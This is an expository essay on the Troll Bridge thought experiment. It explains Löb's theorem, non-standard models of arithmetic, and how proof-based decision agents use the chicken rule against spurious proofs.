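# Troll Bridge and Proof-Based Agents That Reason About Their Own Soundness

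## The question, and the logic needed to follow it

Troll Bridge is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. A traveller can cross a stream by a bridge or go through the water, which is worse. A troll watches the bridge and will blow it up, with the traveller on it, if the traveller crosses for a bad reason such as faulty logic. If the traveller crosses for a good reason, the troll does nothing. Suppose the traveller is a careful reasoner that acts only on what it can prove. It validly proves that if it crosses the bridge, the bridge will explode, so it goes through the water. Yet as far as any onlooker can tell, its logic had no faults, and the troll would have had no grounds for blowing up the bridge.

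Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, described the problem in the post *Troll Bridge*. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat and, with less certainty, the story to someone he names only as Tsvi. In the formal version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's axioms lead to a contradiction, which is what "bad reason" means here. Whether the bridge is safe to cross therefore depends on whether the agent's own logic is consistent. Can an agent that reasons by proof judge its own reliability? And if it refuses to cross because of what it has proved about itself, is that refusal sound?

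These questions don't arise in older models of rational choice, because those models place the agent outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Scott Garrabrant look at agents that are part of their environment and so have to reason about themselves. One of their examples, which needs no formal logic, is an agent that nearly always takes the left path. It reasons that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that it "would then be insane", with all sorts of bad consequences, so it goes left. Demski and Garrabrant hold that something has gone wrong if this is the agent's only reason for going left. The reasoning is circular, because the agent rejects the right path on the ground that it would take it only if damaged, and that is true because it rejects the right path.

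Troll Bridge does not obviously contain the same mistake. A commenter on Demski's post rephrased the traveller's argument so that it looks reasonable. Suppose I cross. Then I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I proved that my logic is consistent. But a logic that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the bridge blows up, and I had better not cross. Demski accepted the paraphrase and replied that the reasoning is neither obviously pathological nor obviously sane. Kurt Gödel proved the step from "proves its own consistency" to "inconsistent". The full argument uses a stronger, related theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

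### Proofs as numbers

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few axioms fix the behaviour of zero, the successor operation (adding one), addition and multiplication. An induction scheme adds one axiom for every formula of the language: if the formula holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of all numbers. There are infinitely many axioms, but a machine can still check whether any given sentence is one of them. It can also check proofs, since a proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference. This makes PA convenient for an idealised agent, which can go through all possible proofs in order and see what each one establishes.

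Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers so that arithmetic could express statements about them. Each symbol gets a number, and a fixed method packs a sequence of numbers into a single one, so every formula and every proof has a code. The details of the scheme hardly matter, provided that a machine can convert expressions to codes and back. A program can then decide whether the relation "n codes a proof of the formula with code m" holds between two given numbers. Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explain that PA can represent every computable relation. PA therefore has a formula Prf(n, m) for this one, and for any particular n and m it proves the formula or its negation, whichever is correct.

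The sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of φ" is also a sentence of arithmetic, abbreviated □φ. Schwarz warns that the box is slightly misleading, because □φ contains only the code number of φ, not φ itself. The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ expresses that PA proves a contradiction. Programs are computations too, so when program code defines the agent and the troll, "the agent crosses" and "the bridge blows up" also have counterparts in arithmetic. PA can therefore prove things about an agent that searches for PA proofs.

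The notation "PA ⊢ φ" is easy to confuse with □φ. "PA ⊢ φ" is a claim about PA, made from outside it, that a proof of φ exists. □φ is a sentence in PA's own language, which PA might prove, refute or leave undecided. Nearly all the difficulty of the subject comes from this difference.

### Consistent, sound, and provably consistent

PA is *consistent* if it does not prove ⊥. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so PA is consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence it does not prove. PA is *sound* if every sentence it proves is true of the natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, because ⊥ is false. The converse fails, because a consistent theory can still prove false sentences.

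The claim that PA *proves that it is consistent* is different again. It means that the sentence ¬□⊥, also written Con(PA), is a theorem of PA. Such a proof would give little reassurance because, as Schwarz points out, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency.

Mathematicians generally take PA to be consistent and sound, on grounds that lie outside PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* mentions the best-known formal argument, Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that PA is consistent, which uses a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers and that PA cannot justify. People watching the agent at the bridge therefore have decent reasons to trust its logic. The agent's trouble is that, if it may use only PA, it cannot turn those reasons into a proof.

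A single sentence of arithmetic can express PA's consistency but not its soundness, because Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. The nearest substitute is the *reflection principle*, a scheme with a separate instance □φ → φ (if PA proves φ, then φ) for each sentence φ. If PA is sound, all of these instances are true. Löb's theorem establishes which of them PA proves.

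### What PA proves about its own proofs

Logicians summarize what PA can prove about □ in three facts, called the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave an early version in 1939, and Löb put them into their current form.

- **D1.** If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. Whatever PA proves, it also proves that it proves.
- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). PA proves that its theorems are closed under modus ponens, the rule that takes one from "φ" and "if φ then ψ" to "ψ".
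- **D3.** PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. PA proves, for each φ, that if φ is provable then its provability is provable.

D1 holds because a proof of φ has some definite code n, and PA can prove by calculation that n codes a proof of φ. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ and then the line ψ, is a proof of ψ, and PA can carry out this construction on codes. D3 is D1 turned into a theorem of PA. Its full derivation takes about a dozen tedious pages, which Schwarz omits.

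For an agent that searches for proofs, D1 means that if the search succeeds, PA can verify the success by checking the proof it found. PA can also verify the result of any other computation that ends. This includes a failed search with a fixed limit, such as all proofs shorter than a million symbols, because PA can check the whole run and confirm that it found nothing. If a search with no limit fails, it runs forever, so no particular step shows the failure and there is no finished calculation for PA to check.

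Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, concerns one such failure, the failure to find a contradiction:

**If PA is consistent, then PA does not prove ¬□⊥.**

The same result holds for every other unlimited search. PA proves □⊥ → □φ for any φ, since anything follows from a contradiction. So if PA proved ¬□φ, it would also prove ¬□⊥, and would then be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it never proves that a sentence is unprovable in PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists a version of this among the "unexpected theorems" that set the logic of □ apart from other logics of necessity.

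A stronger system does not get round the theorem. Adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom produces a theory that proves PA consistent but does not prove its own consistency, and adding that as a further axiom leaves the next theory with the same gap. J. Barkley Rosser expressed consistency differently, using a predicate that counts something as a proof of φ only if no proof with a smaller code establishes the negation of φ. PA proves its own "consistency" in this sense, but only because the predicate excludes proofs that conflict with earlier ones, and it has to violate at least one of the derivability conditions to do so. Rosser's predicate therefore gives the agent no new reason to trust its logic.

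### Löb's theorem

Gödel's original construction used a sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to its own *provability*. Is it provable or not? Nothing in the sentence seems to settle the matter either way. Löb's answer was that it is always provable, and it came out of something more general:

**If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.**

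In other words, if PA can prove φ from the assumption that φ is provable, then PA can prove φ without that assumption. This is surprising because one would normally expect the assumption to help, and to need justification of its own.

Löb's proof resembles Curry's paradox, which Schwarz illustrates with Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, there is a Santa Claus". Assume that S is true. Then the conditional holds and its if-part is true, so there is a Santa Claus. This shows that if S is true, there is a Santa Claus, which is S itself. So S is true without any assumption, and it follows that there is a Santa Claus. In ordinary language this is a paradox about truth. Arithmetic has no truth predicate for its own sentences, so Löb's proof uses "provable" where Curry's argument uses "true", and the result is a theorem instead of a paradox.

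The proof builds its self-referring sentence using the *diagonal lemma*. The lemma states that for any property of code numbers that a formula of arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code has that property. Strictly, the sentence does not mean that it has the property, because the lemma provides only the equivalence.

Now suppose that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. The steps follow Schwarz's version.

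1. PA ⊢ S ↔ (□S → φ). *The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then φ".*
2. PA ⊢ S → (□S → φ). *This is one half of line 1.*
3. PA ⊢ □(S → (□S → φ)). *PA has proved line 2, so by D1 it proves that line 2 is provable.*
4. PA ⊢ □S → □(□S → φ). *By D2: if S is provable, so is what follows from S.*
5. PA ⊢ □S → (□□S → □φ). *D2 again, applied to the conditional inside the second box.*
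6. PA ⊢ □S → □□S. *This is D3 for the sentence S.*
7. PA ⊢ □S → □φ. *Line 6 supplies the □□S that line 5 asks for. So if S is provable, φ is provable.*
8. PA ⊢ □φ → φ. *This is the supposition, and it enters only here.*
9. PA ⊢ □S → φ. *Chain lines 7 and 8 together.*
10. PA ⊢ S. *Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so PA proves the left-hand side as well.*
11. PA ⊢ □S. *By D1, since PA has just proved S.*
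12. PA ⊢ φ. *Lines 9 and 11, by modus ponens.*

Given a proof of □φ → φ, anyone can follow the twelve lines to write out a proof of φ, so an agent that searches long enough will find one. PA also proves Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ, so an agent confined to PA can use the theorem as a step in its own reasoning.

One instance of the reflection principle is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which means "if PA proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, this is true simply because PA does not prove that 0 = 1, so anyone who trusts PA will accept it. But if PA proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent PA does not prove the sentence. Gödel's second theorem follows, because PA refutes 0 = 1, which makes the sentence equivalent in PA to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", or Con(PA).

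PA does prove "if PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it proves 2 + 2 = 4, and a conditional follows from its consequent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, PA proves the instances of reflection for exactly those sentences that it proves anyway, so these instances add nothing to what it can prove. *Löb's theorem*, an article on the mathematical explanation site Arbital, remarks that the instances PA can't prove are the ones that would massively increase our confidence in PA.

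The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) reads □ as "the agent believes", following the logician Raymond Smullyan's parallel between systems that prove and reasoners who believe. Löb's theorem holds for an agent's beliefs if the agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it believes them, believes every theorem of its logic, and can form self-referring sentences. If such an agent also has "whatever I believe is true" as an axiom, it ends up believing everything. Ahrenbach argues that the most widely used formal logics of knowledge and belief fail in this way. Their defenders can answer that those logics contain no self-referring sentences, but he replies that they then don't describe reasoners who are at all like people. Either way, an agent that reasons in PA can't avoid the problem by excluding self-referring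 sentences, because the diagonal lemma builds them from plain arithmetic. The same limit is called the Löbian obstacle when the agent has to trust a more capable successor and not just itself.

### Models of PA in which □⊥ holds

Models help us picture what PA leaves open. A model of PA is a collection of objects, with one object chosen as zero and operations chosen as successor, addition and multiplication, such that every axiom of PA is true. The ordinary natural numbers are the *standard* model. PA also has other models, and most of the strangeness of Troll Bridge arises in them.

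By Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of PA. If PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥, so □⊥ is true in some model of PA. In that model, some object c satisfies the formula "c codes a proof of ⊥".

This sounds like a contradiction, but it isn't one, because c is not an ordinary number. For each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, PA can prove by calculation that the number doesn't code a proof of ⊥, and whatever PA proves holds in every model of PA. So c must be an extra element of the model, greater than all the ordinary numbers. Logicians call such elements *non-standard*. The "proof" that c codes has a non-standard length, so nobody could ever write it out in full. It satisfies PA's formula for being a proof of a contradiction, but that doesn't make PA inconsistent.

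Adding □⊥ to PA as an axiom gives the promised example of a theory that is consistent but proves falsehoods. It is consistent because it has a model, and unsound because it proves that PA is inconsistent, which is false. The theory proves that some number codes a proof of ⊥, yet it also proves, separately for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number does not code such a proof.

PA proves □⊥ → □φ for every φ, so in a model of PA where □⊥ holds, every sentence counts as provable, including those that are false in that model. For each false sentence φ, the reflection instance □φ → φ fails there. Löb's theorem can also be stated in terms of models. If PA does not prove φ, then there is a model of PA in which □φ is true and φ is false, so PA cannot prove □φ → φ.

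Programs can also behave differently in such a model. For example, a program that checks all proofs in order and halts when it finds a contradiction will in reality run forever, but in the model it halts at a step whose number is non-standard. Similarly, an agent whose choice depends on an unlimited search for proofs may, in some of these models, take an action that it never takes in reality. When the agent at the bridge supposes for the sake of argument that it crosses, it has to reason about every situation that PA's axioms allow, including models in which □⊥, the troll's condition for blowing up the bridge, is true.

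## How a proof-based agent chooses, and why it needs the chicken rule

The type of agent in Troll Bridge grew out of *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent using UDT considers what follows if its algorithm yields a certain action everywhere the algorithm runs. A *proof-based agent* takes "what follows" to mean what PA can prove. Soares and Fallenstein give a few-line algorithm for such an agent in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Here A() is the action that the agent's program returns, and U() is the utility that the world's program returns. The agent has the source code of both programs. A program can contain its own source code by a construction much like the diagonal lemma.

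```
for each utility u, from highest to lowest:
    for each action a, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u":
            return a
return the default action
```

Suppose two identical agents of this kind play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent first looks for a proof that some action leads to utility 3. Identical programs return the same action, so neither cooperating nor defecting leads to 3, and the agent finds no such proof. It then tries utility 2, proves that if it cooperates its copy will too, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because a proof about U() covers every place in the world where the agent's program runs.

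No real program could carry out the line "if PA proves", because the search never ends when there is no proof. The ideal version therefore gets unlimited proof search from a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops. To learn whether φ is provable, the agent asks the oracle whether a program that searches for a proof of φ ever stops. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, accept this idealisation because they offer the algorithm as a definition of choosing well and don't expect anyone to run it. Vladimir Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, also prefers the oracle because an earlier formalisation stopped at a fixed proof length, which he considers an arbitrary constant that nothing in the description of the world determined.

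Even with an oracle, the agent can only do as well as its proofs allow. If chance affects the outcome, or if the world contains other agents that search for proofs about this one, PA may prove nothing useful, in which case the agent falls back on its default.

### Conditionals about actions the agent will not take

A() is a fixed program that returns one action. To choose sensibly, the agent has to compare that action with the others, so it needs to reason about what would happen if A() returned an action that it doesn't return. The algorithm does this using statements of the form "A() = a → U() = u".

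The arrow is the ordinary "if" of logic, so a conditional is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. If the agent doesn't take action a, then "if the agent takes a, it gets nothing" and "if the agent takes a, it gets a million" are both true. This is harmless by itself, since the agent acts on what PA proves and many truths are not provable. It becomes a problem when PA can prove A() ≠ a, because PA can then derive "A() = a → U() = u" for every u, regardless of what action a is worth.

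Philosophers call a conditional with a logically impossible first half a *counterpossible*. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein give the example that if P = NP, meaning that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, then the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. This would still seem right after somebody had proved that P ≠ NP. But in formal logic the opposite conditional would also hold, because everything follows from a falsehood.

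When the outcome depends only on the action, one can avoid the difficulty by replacing the agent with a trivial program that always outputs a and seeing what U() returns, as Benson-Tilsen (2014) grants in *UDT with Known Search Order*. But the purpose of the proof-based approach is to understand agents that can recognise other copies of themselves by deduction. To replace the agent everywhere, one must already have found all those copies, which is a large part of the problem.

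### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. U() simply returns the number of dollars that A() takes. It is hard to think of an easier decision, but *Embedded Agency* describes a plausible-looking agent that gets it wrong. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

(A() = 5 → U() = x) ∧ (A() = 10 → U() = y)

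where x is greater than y and both come from the list 0, 5, 10. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect the search to fail, since the ten is worth more. In fact, if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five.

To see why, let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0", which is the case x = 5 and y = 0.

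1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of the kind it is looking for, and takes the five.
3. U() then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. "A() = 10" is false, so the second half of P is true as well, and so is P.
5. PA has the code of both programs and can go through steps 1 to 4 itself. So PA ⊢ □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

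When the search has a length limit, step 6 needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, and the limit must be large enough to allow the proof.

Demski and Garrabrant call the result a *spurious proof*. The proof is valid and its conclusion is true. The agent leaves the ten because it has proved that taking the ten would yield 0, and PA can prove this only because the agent leaves the ten. Checking the proof more carefully therefore doesn't help. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, illustrates this with an agent that accepts a proof from outside, verifies it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can give this agent a valid proof that leads it to make a bad choice. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that such proofs are a problem for UDT.

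*Embedded Agency* acknowledges that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten when it doesn't. Benson-Tilsen derives the same failure for an agent that treats the bills alike. It looks for one provable utility for each bill and takes the bill with the higher figure. Suppose PA proves A() = 5. Then it also proves A() ≠ 10, and therefore "A() = 10 → U() = 0". If 0 is the first value the agent tests for the ten, it records 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and takes the five. So if "A() = 5" is provable, it is true. PA can prove that conditional, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A() = 5, and the agent takes the five.

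This derivation requires that PA can prove the order in which the agent tests the values. If the derivation worked without this fact, one could swap the two bills and prove A() = 10 in the same way, and PA would be inconsistent.

Searching for short proofs first does not always keep the agent from acting on a spurious proof. It works for the two bills, because proving that the five yields 5 and the ten yields 10 takes only a few lines. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly grow when the world becomes more complicated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of replacing U() with a program that provably does the same thing but is harder to analyse. The agent then finds the spurious proof first, because it bypasses the complications that the genuine proof has to work through.

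A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested a more refined test that would discard a conditional if its shortest proof works by disproving its "if" part. The reply was that someone could defeat the test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Whether the agent behaved well would then depend on details of how it lists proofs, which nobody had a good theory of.

### The chicken rule

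Vladimir Nesov's fix targets the sentence A() ≠ a, from which the spurious conditionals follow, rather than the conditionals themselves. Slepnev's post presents the idea as joint work with Nesov and gives the agent three steps.

1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such u, give up.
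3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Step 1 is the *chicken rule*, and an agent that follows it "plays chicken with the universe". Nesov recalled in the comments working it out that April, as an instruction to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

If PA is sound, the agent never has to follow this seemingly perverse instruction to do something because it has proved that it won't. Suppose PA proved that the agent doesn't take the five. By step 1 the agent would then take the five, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The same argument applies to the ten, so with a sound PA the agent reaches step 2 with no proof that it will leave either bill.

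Slepnev originally wrote that a proof of A() ≠ a would make the theory inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" when a reader objected. The distinction depends on the order in which the rule checks the actions. Suppose it checks the five first. If PA proves A() ≠ 5, then by D1 it also proves that A() ≠ 5 is provable. Since PA can reason about the agent's code, it proves that the rule applies and that A() = 5, which is a contradiction. Consistency is therefore enough to rule out such a proof for the first action. If PA instead proves A() ≠ 10, the same reasoning shows only that PA proves the rule already applied to the five, and therefore that A() ≠ 5 is provable. A consistent but unsound theory could prove this even if it were false. If PA is sound, A() ≠ 5 is actually provable, and the contradiction follows as before.

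With the chicken rule, the agent chooses correctly between the bills. From the code of U() alone, PA proves that the five yields 5 and the ten yields 10. If PA also proved that the ten yields 0, it could prove that taking the ten would make U() both 10 and 0, and therefore that the agent doesn't take the ten. A sound PA doesn't prove that last statement, so each bill has exactly one provable value, and the agent takes the ten.

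Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem. One box holds 1,000 dollars. A second box holds 1,000,000 dollars if a predictor has run the agent's program and found that the agent will take only that box. Otherwise, the second box is empty. The agent proves that taking only the second box yields 1,000,000 and that taking both yields 1,000, and the chicken rule again excludes any other provable values. So it takes only the second box. In general, if PA proves that some action is the best, the agent takes it. Slepnev explains that the world is still deterministic, but PA can no longer prove which action the agent will take.

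### The implicit rule, and modal UDT

The algorithm at the start of this section also gets the ten dollars, even though it has no chicken clause. It doesn't need an explicit one because it searches from the highest utility down.

Suppose PA proves A() ≠ a. Then PA also proves that a leads to any utility, including the highest on the list. The algorithm therefore stops in its first round and returns either a or another action for which PA proves the highest utility. If PA is sound, the algorithm can't return a, so it returns the other action and the agent does get the highest utility. So, as Soares and Fallenstein conclude, either the agent gets the best outcome or there is no action that PA proves the agent won't take. A spurious proof that the ten yields 0 can't mislead this agent, because it finds the proof that the ten yields 10 before it gets down to 0.

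The protection works only when the algorithm is choosing its own action. Soares and Fallenstein also use it to judge what some other program ought to do. Their example is a program that always outputs Low, although High would earn 3, Med 2 and Low 1. PA easily proves that this program doesn't output Med, and hence that if it outputs Med, it earns 3. If the algorithm considers Med before High, it identifies Med as the program's best option. This causes no contradiction, because the program still outputs Low. In their longer paper, they wonder what it means to ask what would happen if such a program chose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

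An agent that depends on the world only through questions of provability has a compact description in provability logic, the logic of □. *Modal UDT*, or MUDT, is the name for a proof-based agent in this form, since provability logic is a modal logic, a logic of operators such as "necessarily". *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial on the translation, begins with a world that pays 10 for one action and 5 for the other. Let A stand for "the agent takes the ten" and U for "the utility is 10". Then the world and the agent come down to two lines:

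- U ↔ A
- A ↔ □(A → U)

The agent takes the ten if PA proves that taking it would yield 10, and otherwise takes the five. PA proves the first line, so it proves A → U. This makes the right-hand side of the second line true, so the agent takes the ten.

The second line seems to define A in terms of itself. By a theorem of provability logic, if every A on the right-hand side is inside a box, there is an equivalent sentence that doesn't mention A. In this case that sentence is "true". The agent always meets the condition, because it can only reason about the world and can't run it. The world can run the agent, so A may appear outside the box in the first line. The tutorial cautiously describes finding these sentences and their truth values as a mechanical task. If so, an ordinary computer can work out what the idealised agent would do, at least in worlds simple enough to describe this way, even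 though the agent itself needs an oracle.

### Is there any other way?

The chicken rule is an odd thing to build into a reasoner, so we would like to know whether something more natural could replace it. Benson-Tilsen answers this question for one class of simple agents, under the following assumptions.

- There are finitely many actions, and the utility depends only on which action the agent takes, whatever procedure led to it.
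- The world is *transparent*: for each action, PA proves the conditional that gives its true utility.
- The agent has a halting oracle for provability in PA, and PA is sound.
- For each action the agent tests the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves. It then takes the action with the highest record, and in a tie the one that comes later in its list.
- The search order is simple, and PA knows it.

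Under these assumptions, the agent records for each action either its true utility or the first utility it tests. PA always proves the true value. If PA also proves a false value, it can prove that the agent doesn't take the action, and therefore every value for that action, including the first one tested.

Benson-Tilsen uses Löb's theorem repeatedly to work out from these numbers which action the agent takes. With the two bills, and the ten later in the list, the agent takes the five exactly when the first value it tests for the ten is below both 5 and the first value it tests for the five. For example, an agent that first tests 0 for the ten and 5 for the five mistakenly takes the five, but an agent that first tests 10 for both doesn't.

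Suppose the designer knows the actions and the possible utilities, but not which action leads to which utility. Benson-Tilsen proves that a search order guarantees the best available outcome only if, for every action, the agent begins with a value at least as high as any possible utility. This requirement acts as a chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take a, the agent would record an unbeatable value for a and would then choose an action with such a record, contrary to what PA had proved.

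The proof considers the action i whose first tested value is lowest, and supposes that this value is below some possible utility y. If another action actually yields y, Löb's theorem produces a proof that the agent doesn't take i, and the agent rejects i however much it would have yielded. The last step requires that i could yield more than y, so the argument is simplest when utilities have no upper limit. A later version of the theorem assumes this and drops the fixed search order. It covers any agent that learns about the world only by asking which utilities provably follow from which actions, and that would reach a decision given any consistent pattern of answers. To do as well as possible in every simple world, such an agent has to play chicken against each of its actions.

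The assumptions exclude much of what makes UDT interesting. If the world contains a second proof-searching agent, PA often can't prove what that agent will do, and transparency fails. Benson-Tilsen also doesn't regard the chicken rule as a satisfactory solution, since the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself. It is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule, and the rule doesn't extend in any straightforward way to agents that use probabilities. Benson-Tilsen takes the theorem as "some small evidence" that agents which know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to cripple their self-knowledge in this way.

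The chicken rule also has an odd effect on what the agent considers when it evaluates an action it won't take. Slepnev's three-step agent takes the ten, but PA doesn't prove that it leaves the five, so there are models of PA in which it takes the five. PA proves the true value of each bill, and these proofs exist in every model, so the agent takes the five only in models where A() ≠ 5 counts as provable, which triggers the chicken rule. If the rule checks the five first, PA can prove that a proof of A() ≠ 5 leads to a contradiction, so □⊥ holds in every model of PA in which the agent takes the five. This makes no difference with the two bills, because a five-dollar bill is worth five dollars in those models too.

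## The Troll Bridge proof, step by step

At the bridge, unlike with the two bills, it matters that □⊥ holds in some models of PA, because the troll ties the payoff to PA's consistency. Crossing the bridge is worth +10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't, and going through the stream is worth 0 in either case. As a program, the world looks like this, with "stay" short for staying off the bridge:

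```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent:   return −10
    if A() = cross and PA is consistent:     return +10
    if A() = stay:                           return 0
```

The troll, like the agent, can consult the halting oracle, which tells it whether PA is consistent.

Demski wrote *Troll Bridge* in 2019 because Eisenstat's results had circulated for some time only as abstract mathematics, without the bridge or the troll, so they were hard to understand and look up.

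The agent is the one that searches from the highest utility down. The order of its tests matters, so we specify that it tries crossing before staying at each utility. It stays by default.

```
A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = +10":   return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = +10":    return stay
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 0":     return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 0":      return stay
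    return stay
```

PA can prove from the code of U() that staying yields 0, so the agent always decides by the fourth test and needs no line about −10.

Let C stand for "the agent crosses", or A() = cross. The sentence to prove is L, "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10", or C → U() = −10. The proof needs three facts that PA can prove from the two programs.

- **What the troll does.** If the agent crosses, then U() = −10 if □⊥ holds and U() = +10 if it doesn't.
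- **What makes the agent cross.** If PA proves C → U() = +10, the agent crosses, because this is its first test.
- **What the agent must have found if it crosses.** If C, then PA proves C → U() = +10 or PA proves C → U() = 0, because only those two lines return "cross".

A commenter asked how anyone can draw conclusions from an agent's source code despite the halting problem, the fact that no program can decide in general whether other programs stop. Demski answered that the proof assumes an output, so it only has to consider the cases in which the program returns that output.

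### From □L to L

All of the following takes place inside PA, until the last line.

1. □L. *Assumption: PA proves that crossing yields −10.*
2. C. *Assumption: the agent crosses.*
3. □(C → U() = +10) or □(C → U() = 0). *The agent crossed, so one of these proofs exists.*
4. □¬C. *By line 1, PA also proves that crossing yields −10. The utility can't be two different numbers, so PA can combine the two proofs into a proof that the agent doesn't cross.*
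5. □(C → U() = +10). *PA refutes C, so it proves every conditional that begins with C.*
6. □□(C → U() = +10). *By D3, PA also proves that it has this proof.*
7. □C. *PA proves that such a proof makes the agent cross. With line 6, it proves that the agent crosses.*
8. □⊥. *Lines 4 and 7: PA proves both ¬C and C.*
9. U() = −10. *The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge.*
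10. C → U() = −10. *This discharges the assumption in line 2. The result is L.*
11. □L → L. *This discharges the assumption in line 1.*
12. PA ⊢ L. *PA has proved line 11 without any assumptions, so Löb's theorem applies.*

The proof can assume both lines 1 and 2, even though they can't both be true if PA is consistent. Logic allows any assumption, as long as whatever follows from it stays conditional on it. Line 11 is still conditional, and only Löb's theorem, in line 12, turns "if PA proves L, then L" into L.

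We can check that this pattern of argument doesn't prove too much by trying it on K, the sentence "if the agent crosses, then 1 = 2". Assume that PA proves K and that the agent crosses. Since PA refutes 1 = 2, a proof of K gives a proof that the agent doesn't cross, so lines 5 to 8 go through and give □⊥. But to obtain K we need 1 = 2 itself, and □⊥ only means that PA proves it. We therefore don't get □K → K, which we need to apply Löb's theorem. In the proof of L, the troll's rule fills this gap by letting us infer the explosion, a fact about the world, from □⊥, a fact about what PA proves.

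### The omitted steps

Demski's post goes directly from line 3 to line 8, concluding that PA is inconsistent "by way of 0=-10 or +10=-10" because it has proved two different utilities for crossing. This skips necessary steps. "If the agent crosses, it gets −10" and "if the agent crosses, it gets +10" are both true of an agent that doesn't cross, so they don't contradict each other. Together they imply only that the agent doesn't cross.

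A reader got stuck at this point, then answered the question in a second comment with the argument in lines 5 to 7. Those lines use the implicit chicken rule, under which the agent crosses if it proves that it won't. PA can prove this, so a proof of ¬C leads to a proof of C.

Another commenter filled the gap by contradiction. Suppose that PA is consistent. Then PA does not prove ¬C, because the agent would respond to such a proof by crossing, and PA could prove that too. But line 4 gives a proof of ¬C, so PA is inconsistent. The argument uses the same mechanism as lines 5 to 7 and shows the chicken rule's role more clearly. The designer added the rule to keep PA from proving ¬C, but the rule makes any proof of ¬C evidence that PA is inconsistent, which is the condition the troll punishes.

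Stuart Armstrong raised a different doubt in the comments. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of L exists but doesn't show what the proof looks like, so he asked how anyone can call the agent's reasoning crazy. Demski replied that the agent treats whatever it can prove about an action as that action's consequences, so the existence of the proof is what matters. One can also write out the proof by following the derivation of Löb's theorem with L in place of φ. No step of the resulting proof involves examining the bridge or looking for an actual fault in PA.

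### Löb's theorem under an assumption

Demski's version also arranges the argument differently. It first supposes that the agent crosses. With that supposition still in force, it derives "if PA proves L, then L" and applies Löb's theorem. Armstrong objected that this is not a valid use of the theorem. It relies on a rule leading from

A → (□B → B)

to

A → B,

and there is no such rule. To see this, he let A be the sentence □B → B itself. The first line is then trivially true, and the second becomes (□B → B) → B, for any B whatsoever. Take B to be ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent, so the conclusion would be "if PA is consistent, then ⊥", or in other words "PA is inconsistent". The supposed rule would let PA prove its own inconsistency.

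The fault is at the step in the derivation of Löb's theorem that uses D1. After PA has proved the self-referring sentence S, D1 lets us conclude that PA also proves □S. But D1 applies only to sentences that PA proves without extra assumptions. If S rests on an extra assumption A, then PA has not proved S, and □S does not follow.

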